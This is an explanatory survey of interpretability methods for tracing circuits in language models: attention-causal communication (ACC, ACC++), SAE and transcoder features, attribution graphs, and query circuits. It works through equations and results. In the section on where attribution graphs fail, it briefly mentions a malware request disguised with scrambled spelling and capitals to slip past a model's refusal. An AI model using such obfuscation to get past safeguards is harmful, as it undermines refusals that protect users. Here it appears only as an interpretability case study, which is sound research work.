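Information flow routes and relevance patching, as Arora and colleagues apply it, both take attention patterns as given. Franco, Crovella and colleagues have developed three methods that explain why a head attends to one token rather than another: sparse attention decomposition (2024), attention-causal communication, or ACC (2025), and ACC++ (2026). All three search for signals, where a signal is what one component writes into a low-dimensional subspace that a later attention head reads when it computes where to attend.

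### Attention scores as a sum of channels

Let $d$ be the destination, the position a head attends from, and $s$ the source, the position it attends to. Before the softmax, the head's score for this pair is the product of a query and a key:

$$A'_{ds} = (W_Q x_d)\cdot(W_K x_s) = x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. The two vectors affect the score only through the query-key matrix $\Omega$. In GPT-2 Small, $\Omega$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because queries and keys have 64 dimensions.

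Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into simple pieces. For a query-key matrix of rank $R$ it gives

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad A'_{ds} = \sum_{k=1}^{R} (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

The left singular vectors $u_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the right singular vectors $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are never negative.

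Each term in the second sum is the product of $\sigma_k$, the destination vector's component along $u_k$, and the source vector's component along $v_k$. If $\sigma_k$ is 4 and the components are 2 and 3, the term adds 24 to the score. If the source vector has no component along $v_k$, the term adds zero, whatever the destination vector contains.

The singular vectors depend only on $\Omega$, so rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way doesn't affect them. The score can also be written as a sum of 64 products of query and key coordinates, but in a model like GPT-2 those coordinates are arbitrary, because the same rotation changes the individual products and leaves every score the same. The channels also don't interfere with one another, because whatever a component writes along $u_k$ at the destination can affect the score only through $v_k$.

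Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few of the 64 channels usually account for the score. They ran GPT-2 Small on 256 IOI prompts and looked at cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one token. They treated the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. For example, if the terms are 6, 3, 1, −1 and −2, the score is 7. The last three terms add up to −2, and adding the 3 would make the sum positive, so the 6 and the 3 are the signal. On the IOI prompts, this rule typically kept 20 terms or fewer, often two or three.

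*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) had also used this decomposition to study how heads communicate. According to Franco and Crovella, that study picked one or two singular vectors by hand in each case and mostly analysed the weights alone. Franco and Crovella's rule picks the channels automatically for each prompt, which matters because they found that the relevant channels change with the input.

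To trace a circuit, they measured how much each earlier head wrote along the directions they had kept. Most earlier heads write something into the dimensions that a given head reads, so nearly all of them would look like possible causes without this restriction. The restricted search generally left a small set that included heads already known to work together on IOI. This first version left out the MLPs and every case in which a head attended to the first token, where heads tend to attend when they have nothing useful to move.

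### Why singular vectors might match features

SVD does not guarantee that the channels correspond to anything meaningful, so *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when a singular vector should point in the same direction as a feature. The paper defines a feature as a fixed direction with a consistent meaning and some function in the model.

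They built a toy model in which they could observe the features directly. It represents each token as a sum of up to 20 features in 10 dimensions and is trained to recover the strength of each feature from the sum. They added one attention head and trained it to attend when the destination contained feature $w_0$ and the source contained feature $w_1$. After training, the head had only one large singular value, and $w_0$ lined up with the top left singular vector and $w_1$ with the top right one.

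Training makes $w_0^\top \Omega w_1$ large and keeps $w_i^\top \Omega w_1$ small for every other feature $w_i$, which pulls $\Omega w_1$ towards $w_0$. In the same way, it pulls $\Omega^\top w_0$ towards $w_1$. Applying $\Omega$ and then $\Omega^\top$ to $w_1$ therefore gives a multiple of $w_1$, so $w_1$ is a right singular vector of $\Omega$. Franco and colleagues proved that the features align exactly with the singular vectors when the features spread evenly in all directions and the head responds to one pair. The alignment is approximate when the features overlap only a little.

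With several pairs, the features have to be nearly at right angles to each other, since singular vectors are. This also happened in a larger version of the toy model, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, where all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors. It probably helped that the 20 pairs had different target strengths, because when two singular values are equal, any rotation within their two channels gives an equally valid decomposition. When the head had more features to detect than dimensions, some features had to share a channel, though most singular vectors still matched one feature.

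The toy model assumes that heads attend because of particular pairs of features. It can show that alignment follows from this assumption, but not that the assumption holds for language models. Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few channels supply most of the score, as they should if a head attends because of a few aligned features.

The researchers followed the heads of an IOI circuit in Pythia-160M through training. The contributions were spread over many channels at first but became concentrated, and by the end one to four channels were typically enough to account for the attention. The concentration disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so it doesn't come merely from the matrix having a low rank or a few dominant singular values. The largest contributions often came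 from channels with some of the smallest singular values.

The scores of some heads in the circuit never became strongly concentrated, possibly because these heads respond to more features. Franco and colleagues also note that some singular vectors in real models may match directions common to many features. A concentrated score shows which directions matter for one attention decision, but showing that a direction has a meaning requires further evidence.

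### Attention-causal communication

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, stated the idea as a precise problem. When a head attends from $d$ to $s$, the task is to find the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to $s$ if those components had not written into that subspace.

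Two things make this hard. There are infinitely many subspaces to search, and the softmax makes attention a nonlinear function of the scores. For the search, ACC considers only subspaces that the head's singular vectors span. For the softmax, Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, their conference poster on ACC, describe a linear substitute called relative attention:

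$$\tilde{A}_{ds} = A'_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \neq s} A'_{dj} .$$

Relative attention is the score of the source token $s$ minus the average score of the other tokens the head can attend to. Counting positions from 1, the head can attend to $d$ tokens, including $s$, so uniform attention would give each a weight of $1/d$. Whenever the actual attention on $s$ exceeds $1/d$, relative attention is positive, because the softmax exponentiates the scores and the average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average. Removing enough contributions to reduce relative attention to zero therefore guarantees that attention on $s$ is no higher than uniform.

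The converse is false. With scores of 1, 4 and −4, the first token has a relative attention of 1, but its real attention is only 0.05, far below a third. Relative attention can stay positive after the head has effectively stopped attending, so a method that relies on it may keep removing components longer than necessary.

Relative attention is linear, so ACC can split it into channels in the same way as a score. It keeps the smallest set of singular vectors whose terms add up to the whole, the same rule as in 2024. It then splits the contribution through those channels among the upstream components and again keeps the smallest set of components that adds up to the whole.

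ACC also covers the cases the earlier study skipped. Franco and Crovella found signals that make heads attend to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. They call these control signals. Some of the singular vectors behind them are nearly identical across several heads, so one write to the residual stream could make many heads attend to the first token at once.

### ACC++ step by step

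ACC++ makes two main changes to ACC. First, it treats each combination of a component and a channel as a separate candidate. ACC chooses a subspace and a set of components separately, then assigns the whole subspace to every chosen component. If component A matters through channel 1 and component B through channel 2, ACC returns both components with both channels, while ACC++ can return A with channel 1 and B with channel 2. Second, ACC++ measures the effect on the actual attention weight, after the softmax, instead of using relative attention.

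For a given prompt, Franco and colleagues run the model once, store the activations and then proceed as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, $d$ and $s$, on which its attention is high.
2. Split the residual vector at $d$ into the outputs $o_c$ of all upstream components $c$, which are the token embeddings and the heads and MLPs of earlier layers.
3. Project each output onto each left singular vector of the head. Component $c$ and channel $k$ together give one candidate signal, $(u_k \cdot o_c)\,u_k$.
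4. Score every candidate by how much it contributes to the attention weight $A_{ds}$.
5. Remove the candidate with the highest score, recompute the attention weight, and repeat with the next one until the weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. The removed candidates are the signals.
6. Do the same on the source side, with right singular vectors.

For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, steps 2 and 3 produce more than 7,500 candidates. Each has a row of contributions $C_{ij}$, one for every token $j$ that the head can attend to:

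$$C_{ij} = \frac{(u_k \cdot o_c)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)}{\sqrt{R}} .$$

All the candidates' rows add up exactly to the head's scores, so removing a candidate just means subtracting its row from the stored scores and applying the softmax again.

On the source side, removing a candidate takes away what component $c$ wrote along $v_k$ at every position the head can attend to, not just at $s$. Attention on $s$ depends on how its score compares with the other positions' scores, so changing only $s$ would miss part of the component's effect.

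Step 4 uses integrated gradients. The path starts with all scores at zero, where attention is uniform, and scales them up together to their real values. If $p_j(t)$ is the attention on token $j$ at a fraction $t$ of the way along, candidate $i$ gets the score

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_{j \le d} C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt .$$

The bracket compares what the candidate adds to $s$ with the average of what it adds to all the tokens, weighted by their current attention. The scores of all candidates sum to $A_{ds} - 1/d$, the amount by which attention exceeds the uniform level. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps. They calculate the scores once and don't update them as they remove candidates.

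The bilinear form is more complicated in some models, which add a constant bias to each query and key, and in the many that use rotary position encoding. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so each distance between tokens has a different query-key matrix. ACC handled the bias with an extra coordinate and rotary encoding with a separate matrix for each distance. ACC++ moves both into the token vectors, so each head needs only one decomposition. For the bias $b_Q$, it finds a vector $c$ with $W_Q c = b_Q$ and adds it to the destination vector, since $W_Q(x_d + c) = W_Q x_d + b_Q$. For rotary encoding, it changes each token vector so that multiplying by $W_Q$ or $W_K$ produces the rotated query or key. Both changes are exact as long as $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have full rank, which Franco and colleagues checked in their models.

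### A worked example

Suppose a head can attend to five tokens, the threshold is 0.5, and there are only three candidates:

| Candidate | Contributions to the five scores | IG score | Attention on the third token without this candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0, 0, 2, 0, 0] | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| B | [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| C | [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.83 |

The contributions add up to [1, 1, 4, 1, 1], and the softmax puts 0.83 of the attention on the third token. Candidate C raises all five scores equally, so it has no effect on attention and its own score is zero. Removing A, the candidate with the highest score, leaves [1, 1, 2, 1, 1] and lowers the third token's attention to 0.40. This is below the threshold, so ACC++ selects A alone.

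A candidate can also increase attention to the third token by lowering the other tokens' scores. If B contributed [−1, −1, 0, −1, −1] instead, it would have the same effect on attention, because lowering every other score by 1 is equivalent to raising the third by 1.

Relative attention gives a different result. The third token's score of 4 exceeds the average of the others by 3, of which A supplies 2 and B supplies 1. Both are needed to reach 3, so a rule based on relative attention would select both.

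The difference here comes largely from where each method stops. The method that uses relative attention stops when it reaches zero, which in this example is an attention of 0.2, while ACC++ stops at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, ACC++ would also have removed B.

Franco and colleagues set the threshold at

$$\tau = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad 1.5 \le k \le 2.5,$$

so 0.5 corresponds to $k = 2.5$ with five tokens. They multiplied every attention weight in their data by $d$ and plotted the distribution, which bends between 1.5 and 2.5. Most weights lie below the bend and are close to uniform, and a small number lie far above it. For English IOI they used $k = 2.5$ and for a version in four languages $k = 1.5$. A lower value gives a larger circuit.

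The rule is a heuristic, and its authors say its effect in other settings is unclear. Long prompts could be a problem. An IOI prompt has roughly 14 to 20 tokens, so with $k = 2.5$ the threshold at the last token is between about 0.13 and 0.18. With 1,000 tokens it would be 0.0025, so a head would count as attending to a token that received only 0.25% of its attention.

Removing candidates cumulatively solves part of the problem of redundant causes. Suppose that two candidates each add 4 to the third token's score and nothing else contributes. The attention is 0.999, and removing either candidate alone only lowers it to 0.93, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters much. ACC++ keeps removing candidates until the attention falls below the threshold, so it selects both.

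ACC++ can still leave out signals that contribute. If three candidates each add 1 to the third token's score and attention starts at 0.83, removing one lowers attention to 0.65 and removing two lowers it to 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, ACC++ selects two and omits the third, although all three contribute equally. Removing the selected signals is enough to bring attention below the threshold, but other signals may also have supported it.

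### Tracing back from the answer

Running these steps once explains one attention decision. To build a circuit, Franco and colleagues start with the components that directly affect the logit of interest, such as the logit of the right answer. If a component is an attention head, they run ACC++ on each of its high attention weights. Each selected signal becomes an edge from the upstream component that produced it. If that component is also a head, they run ACC++ on its attention next, and they continue until no attention is left to explain.

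In IOI, ACC++ can therefore trace how the S-Inhibition Heads influence the Name Movers' queries. In one GPT-2 Small circuit, for example, head 8.6 sends a signal at the last token that affects where head 9.9, a Name Mover, attends. Five MLPs and one head in the same circuit produce a more general signal that marks the indirect object's name as a proper noun. The last token carries a matching mark, so heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend more to that name.

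MLPs can be the source of a signal, but ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write it. In Gemma-2 2B's circuit for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", head 16.3 combines information from "capital" with the last token, "is". MLP 17 then adds a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 look for geographic associations. This head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the last token. Franco and colleagues call MLP 17's contribution crucial, but the trace can't show which parts of the prompt caused it.

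The edges also explain only where heads attend. A component that supplies the content a head copies, but doesn't affect the head's attention, gets no edge to that head. Information flow routes trace the copied content but don't explain where heads attend, so a full account of a head would need both methods.

### How much smaller the circuits became

Franco and colleagues compared the two methods on IOI, Greater-Than and a task where the model predicts a gendered pronoun. The table gives the average circuit size per prompt, first for ACC and then for ACC++. A head counts as a separate node for each pair of tokens it connects.

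| Task | Model | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 |
| Gender pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 → 8 | 806 → 7 |
| Gender pronoun | GPT-2 Small | 114 → 27 | 263 → 28 |
| Gender pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 → 33 | 132 → 52 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | 176 → 45 | 594 → 81 |
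| Greater-Than | Pythia-160M | 78 → 43 | 177 → 88 |

The reduction was greatest in Gemma-2 2B, where the IOI circuit shrank by a factor of 33, from 7,086 edges to 215. The smaller circuit is still hard to read, but a researcher could inspect it, which is hardly possible with the larger one. Under ACC++, the IOI circuits have a similar number of nodes in all three models, even though Gemma-2 2B is more than ten times larger than either of the other two.

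According to Franco and colleagues, the smaller circuits preserve the attention decisions, meaning that removing the selected signals still brings attention below the threshold. This isn't an independent test, because ACC++ searches for signals until that happens. Part of the reduction may also come from the stopping point, as in the worked example. The smaller circuits overlap with patching-based circuits about as much as the ACC circuits do, which is better evidence that they lost little.

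ACC++ also makes the signals simpler. A component can affect a head through several channels at once, and the number of channels is the signal's dimension. With ACC++, most signals in all three tasks are one-dimensional.

### From attention to the answer

ACC++ establishes that its signals cause attention. The 2025 study describes the relationship between its signals and attention patterns as provable, which is true for a single head because one can subtract the signal and recompute the attention weight. This doesn't prove that the signal affects the model's answer, since other heads may attend to the same token or several small changes may cancel out.

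Mueller's objection that C can depend causally on B, and B on A, without C depending on A also applies here, because ACC++ tests one attention decision at a time and never the whole path.

Franco and colleagues therefore tested behaviour separately. They removed or strengthened subsets of the IOI signals in the residual stream, this time letting the rest of the model respond. Both interventions changed performance on IOI substantially. The same interventions on random signals, used as a control, had much weaker effects.

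The interventions were also small. The residual vectors kept almost the same length and direction, with a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 between the vectors before and after. This makes it less likely that performance changed because the model received very unusual inputs.

A small change can still produce a subspace illusion, but two features of ACC++ make an accidental effect less likely. It takes its directions from the weights of a head that reads them, whereas DAS searches for a direction that changes the output. It also removes something that a component actually wrote on that prompt. The tests covered groups of signals, so they support the selection as a whole but don't show that every edge matters for the answer.

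### What the signals respond to

To find out what the signals mean, Franco and colleagues adapted an automatic procedure for describing SAE features. They used all the signals from 100 IOI prompts, between 13,000 and 22,000 in each model.

A direction at the destination says little by itself, because attention depends on a match between two tokens. For a signal with direction $p$, the procedure therefore finds the source direction $q$ that gives the highest attention score together with $p$, which is $\Omega^\top p$ scaled to length 1. If $p$ is a single left singular vector, $q$ is the right singular vector of the same channel. The procedure then searches 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection, for the pairs of tokens with the highest value of

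$$(x_d \cdot p)\,(q \cdot x_s).$$

A language model reads the top 40 examples, with the two tokens marked, and writes a short description. A different language model then judges 20 of these examples mixed with 20 random ones, and accepts an example only if both marked tokens fit the description. A signal counts as interpretable if the second model accepts the top examples more often than the random ones and the difference is statistically significant after correcting for testing many signals.

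In one of the prompts, the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 was described as "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". The examples used for this description include "IRS-1 and IRS-2" from a biology text and variables called x and y in computer code. None of them concerns people's names, so the signal seems to be a general one that the model also uses for IOI.

| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
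|---|---|---|---|
| Signals judged interpretable | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Median accuracy of the judge | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Median precision | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Median recall | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and the earlier study of SAE features reported a median of 0.76. The signals come fairly close to that median in GPT-2 Small, considering that SAEs are trained to find separate features and ACC++ involves no training. They do considerably worse in Gemma-2 2B, the largest and most recent of the three models.

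Given a description with the median precision and recall for Gemma-2 2B, the judge accepts 16 of the 20 top examples but also about 12 of the 20 random ones. Such a description is too broad to be very informative about the signal. Even signals that pass the test may have vague descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Franco and colleagues note that their criterion separates signal from noise but doesn't fully measure how good a description is.

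The language model that wrote the descriptions did not reliably filter out poor ones. It was told to give a description only if it was more than 90% certain, but it gave one for over 99% of the signals in every model. Between 37% and 69% of the signals then failed the test. The judge was also a language model, and no human checked the results at any stage.

For the circuits they discuss in detail, Franco and colleagues used a stronger model to write the descriptions and another to help reduce each trace to its most important paths. The readable diagrams therefore show only selected parts of much larger graphs, and they call the descriptions suggestive but not conclusive. Their interactive viewer shows the text examples behind each description so readers can check it.

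## Per-prompt circuits that keep a trained dictionary or a corrupted query

ACC++ stops tracing when it reaches an MLP. Methods built on trained dictionaries can trace through MLPs because they split an MLP's inputs and outputs into features. They find the circuit without patching or a second prompt. Wu and Barez's query circuits need no dictionary, but finding them requires a second prompt and many runs of the model with altered activations. All of these methods explain one prediction at a time.

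### Dictionary features in Othello-GPT

He et al. tested patch-free tracing on Othello-GPT, a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. When a player traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of their own, the trapped pieces flip to that player's colour. The model receives only the list of moves, so it has to infer the state of the board from them.

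The method starts with SAEs trained on the output of every attention layer and MLP, so whatever a later component reads from the residual stream is approximately a sum of feature directions $d_k$ multiplied by their strengths $w_k$. A feature $k$ at position $j$ contributes to an attention feature $Y$ at position $i$ through head $h$ by

$$A^h_{ij}\, w_k\, \big(e_Y \cdot W_O^h W_V^h d_k\big),$$

where $e_Y$ is the direction that the SAE reads to compute $Y$. With an attention weight of 0.5, a strength of 4 and a value of 1.5 for the last factor, the feature adds 3 to the activation of $Y$. This treats the attention weight and the normalisation scale as constants, as information flow routes do.

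Each attention score depends on two vectors, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, $w_k w_l\, d_k^\top \Omega\, d_l$, with one feature at the destination and one at the source. For MLPs, He and colleagues hold the gate of the activation function constant, as RelP does. They call the result the approximate direct contribution.

The features they found follow the steps of the task. Many early-layer features respond to the position of the current move, and middle-layer features represent the board. The last attention layer has features for empty squares, and the last MLP has features for legal moves, which contribute directly to the matching logits.

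The model represents each piece as "mine" or "the opponent's" from the point of view of whoever just moved, so a white piece changes label after every move. He and colleagues took a random game and traced the most active feature in the second layer's attention output, counting layers from zero. It describes six squares after move 8, when White had just played. Its three largest contributors came from three different moves:

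| Move | Earlier feature | Meaning after move 8 | Main head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, White | One square is mine | Mine | 5 |
| 7, Black | Three squares are mine | The opponent's | 2 |
| 8, White | Two squares are mine, one of them just flipped | Mine | 5 |

Head 5 appears to attend to the player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's. The three contributors supplied only a small part of the feature's activation, but most of the other contributors had the same or nearly the same meaning. He and colleagues also traced how a head in layer 1 attends to the opponent's moves. The feature pairs that contributed most to one of its attention scores combined position embeddings and simple features that indicate whose move it was.

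Another trace explains how the model detects that a piece has just been flipped. The layer 1 MLP feature for this flip received its largest contributions from three features for consecutive moves on one line. The MLP seems to work like a logical AND, marking the middle piece as flipped only when the three moves were white, black and white.

A constant gate works well for an AND but can fail for an OR. The table shows one way for a neuron that zeroes negative inputs (a ReLU) to compute each:

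| Computation | Inputs $a$, $b$ | Output | Contribution of $a$ | Fall in output without $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU$(a + b - 1)$ | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: $1 -$ ReLU$(1 - a - b)$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR: $1 -$ ReLU$(1 - a - b)$ | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR rows, $a$ has switched the neuron off, so its gate is zero and passes on no contribution. The whole output then seems to come from the constant 1. He and colleagues found a feature in layer 4 whose main contributors were constant bias terms, and they suspect an OR of this kind. They note that patching can't identify both inputs of an OR either. But when only one input is present, as in the second row, patching would find it and the approximate direct contribution would not.

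To see how often the approximation matters, they compared it with direct patching, which removes one lower-level feature from an MLP's input and recomputes only that MLP. They used each method to list the five most important lower-level features for each of 180 MLP features from ten games. The average overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.68. Two lists that share four of their five features have an overlap of 0.67, so the methods agree fairly closely about what activates a feature. The comparison doesn't measure the effect on the model's move.

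He and colleagues say they chose representative cases with clean structures and claim no general understanding of the model. Their account of attention is also incomplete because it explains one score at a time, while the attention weight after the softmax also depends on the other scores. Even this small model has about 1,000 active features at each position, so a single attention score could involve up to a million feature pairs.

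### From SAEs to transcoders

SAE graphs were harder to read for ordinary language. While the SAE method of Marks and colleagues was still new, an informal project replicated it on GPT-2 Small and later reported a negative result on an internet forum. The project traced well-known phrases such as "To be or not to be, that is the" and looked first at the feature with the largest effect just before the answer. This feature matched the model's top next token in only two of five examples. Even in those two, most features further upstream had no clear meaning or no obvious connection to the answer. Five examples are too few to establish how often such graphs fail, but they show that a graph of individually interpretable features can still explain very little.

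The path between two SAE features often passes through an MLP, whose effect depends on the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* points out that a connection measured on one prompt may therefore not hold on others. A transcoder replaces the MLP, which He and colleagues had to approximate. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses transcoders to build a graph that is strictly linear for a given input once the attention pattern is fixed. Finding and evaluating a circuit then takes one forward and one backward pass.

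### Attribution graphs

The best-known version of this approach comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

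JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. In the largest transcoders, an average of 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku. They estimate that training a 2-million-feature transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and a 5-million-feature one for the 9B model about 3,800 hours.

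Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features that activated one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. But the ordinary graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph does not show. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

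When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the research model's MLPs with the largest transcoder, the resulting model's top next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial ones. The figure is therefore not an estimate for all text, and it doesn't apply to Haiku.

They trace circuits on a version that stays much closer to the original model. For each prompt, they add back the reconstruction error at every layer and token position as a constant, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed. This local replacement model exactly matches the original's activations and output on that prompt. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't show that the features interact as the model's own components do.

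An attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from it to the target, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. If a source has an activation of 2 and its paths add up to 0.75, the edge is 1.5. A feature's incoming edges sum to its value before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace ends wherever it reaches one.

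A short prompt can produce millions of edges, and pruning works as follows:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value, and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1.
2. Multiply the scaled edges along every path from a node to the output, and add up the results to get the node's influence.
3. Keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total.
4. Of the edges between them, keep those that account for about 98% of the remaining influence.

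Suppose the output receives 3 from feature A and −1 from feature B, and A receives all its input from feature C. A has an influence of 0.75 and B has 0.25. C also has 0.75 because its only path to the output goes through A. Feature B counts even though it lowers the logit, whereas information flow routes give no share to a component that points in the opposite direction. Multiplying along paths also gives a long chain of weak edges little influence.

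Pruning usually leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers label features and combine similar ones by hand. This produced a simple diagram for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for outputting the right letter in the right position, and these activate a feature for outputting "DAG".

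On the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same because the path for approximate size was mostly unaffected. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9, but Ameisen and colleagues warn against interpreting it too strongly, since suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

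Anthropic has open-sourced the tools and used them to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B.

### Checking the graphs by intervention

Finding a graph requires no patching, but Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. They usually reverse the sign of a group's activations and measure how later groups and the answer change. In the acronym example, reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the features for saying "DA".

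Part of this agreement is almost guaranteed, because the tests keep the attention patterns fixed and an edge measures a linear effect under the same conditions. Suppressing a feature therefore nearly always reduces the features it directly activates. Tests of longer paths are more informative. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, they check whether suppressing A also reduces C.

In a broader check, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influences computed from the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, so ranking features by influence is useful, but some individual predictions will be wrong.

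Predictions also become less reliable in layers further from a change. One layer after a change, the effects in the local replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects then diverged more with each layer, especially in size. The researchers suspect that fixing the normalisation scale partly causes this. In the case studies, they often had to set features to large negative multiples of their normal values to change the answer, and they reported the range of layers where the intervention worked best. Because of these choices, the tests are good evidence for the direction of an effect but weak evidence for its size.

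### Where attribution graphs fail

In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. The estimate rests on the researchers' own judgement, so it isn't comparable to the 50% match between the outputs of two models.

Some graphs fail because of reconstruction errors. On one prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, only 37% did. The problem was worse when a user asked Haiku to write malware and disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

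Fixed attention patterns cause another kind of failure. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information passing from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not that a head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, not how it knew that 1945 was the right year. The intervention tests can't reveal this either, because they also keep the attention patterns fixed.

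Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention through pairs of features, as He and colleagues had done for Othello-GPT. With 235 active features at each of two tokens, explaining a single head could require considering about 55,000 pairs. They also warn that the relevant computation may be spread over several heads, so explaining each head separately could mislead.

The graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question may therefore require knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found this suppression by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". The method can build a graph from a single prompt, but here a second prompt helped identify what the graph omitted.

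### Query circuits

Wu and Barez trace the original model's attention heads and MLPs, so they don't have to train a dictionary and they avoid its reconstruction errors. They score edges with EAP-IG, which requires a corrupted version of each query.

For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez keep the answer options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" This works for any multiple-choice question without a specially designed counterfactual. Only the question changes, so the circuit explains how the model connects the question to the options. Mueller and colleagues had instead changed the option labels, for example from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that this mainly finds the edges that match an answer to its label.

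EAP-IG finds worse circuits for a single query than for a whole task. In GPT-2 Small, 1,000-edge circuits for single IOI queries recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a task circuit with as many edges recovered about 65%. The problem was much worse on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model, to do better than random edges.

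Wu and Barez give two reasons. First, gradients are noisy, so an irrelevant edge can get a high score on one query. Averaging over many queries normally dilutes such errors. Second, the method scores each edge separately, so it ignores how edges work together. Using up to 1,000 integration steps instead of 20 didn't help, because more steps only refine the estimate for each separate edge.

### Measuring faithfulness on one query

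Single queries also make faithfulness harder to measure. Let $L_q$ be the model's score on the original query, $L_{q'}$ its score on the corrupted one, and $L_C$ the circuit's score on the original. The normalised faithfulness score (NFS) is the same ratio that Hanna and colleagues use, $(L_C - L_{q'})/(L_q - L_{q'})$. On IOI, it usually lies between 0 and 1. On an exam question, the model may do almost as well or badly without the question, which makes the denominator small. Wu and Barez therefore propose normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

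$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_q - L_C}{L_q - L_{q'}}\right|,\, 1\right).$$

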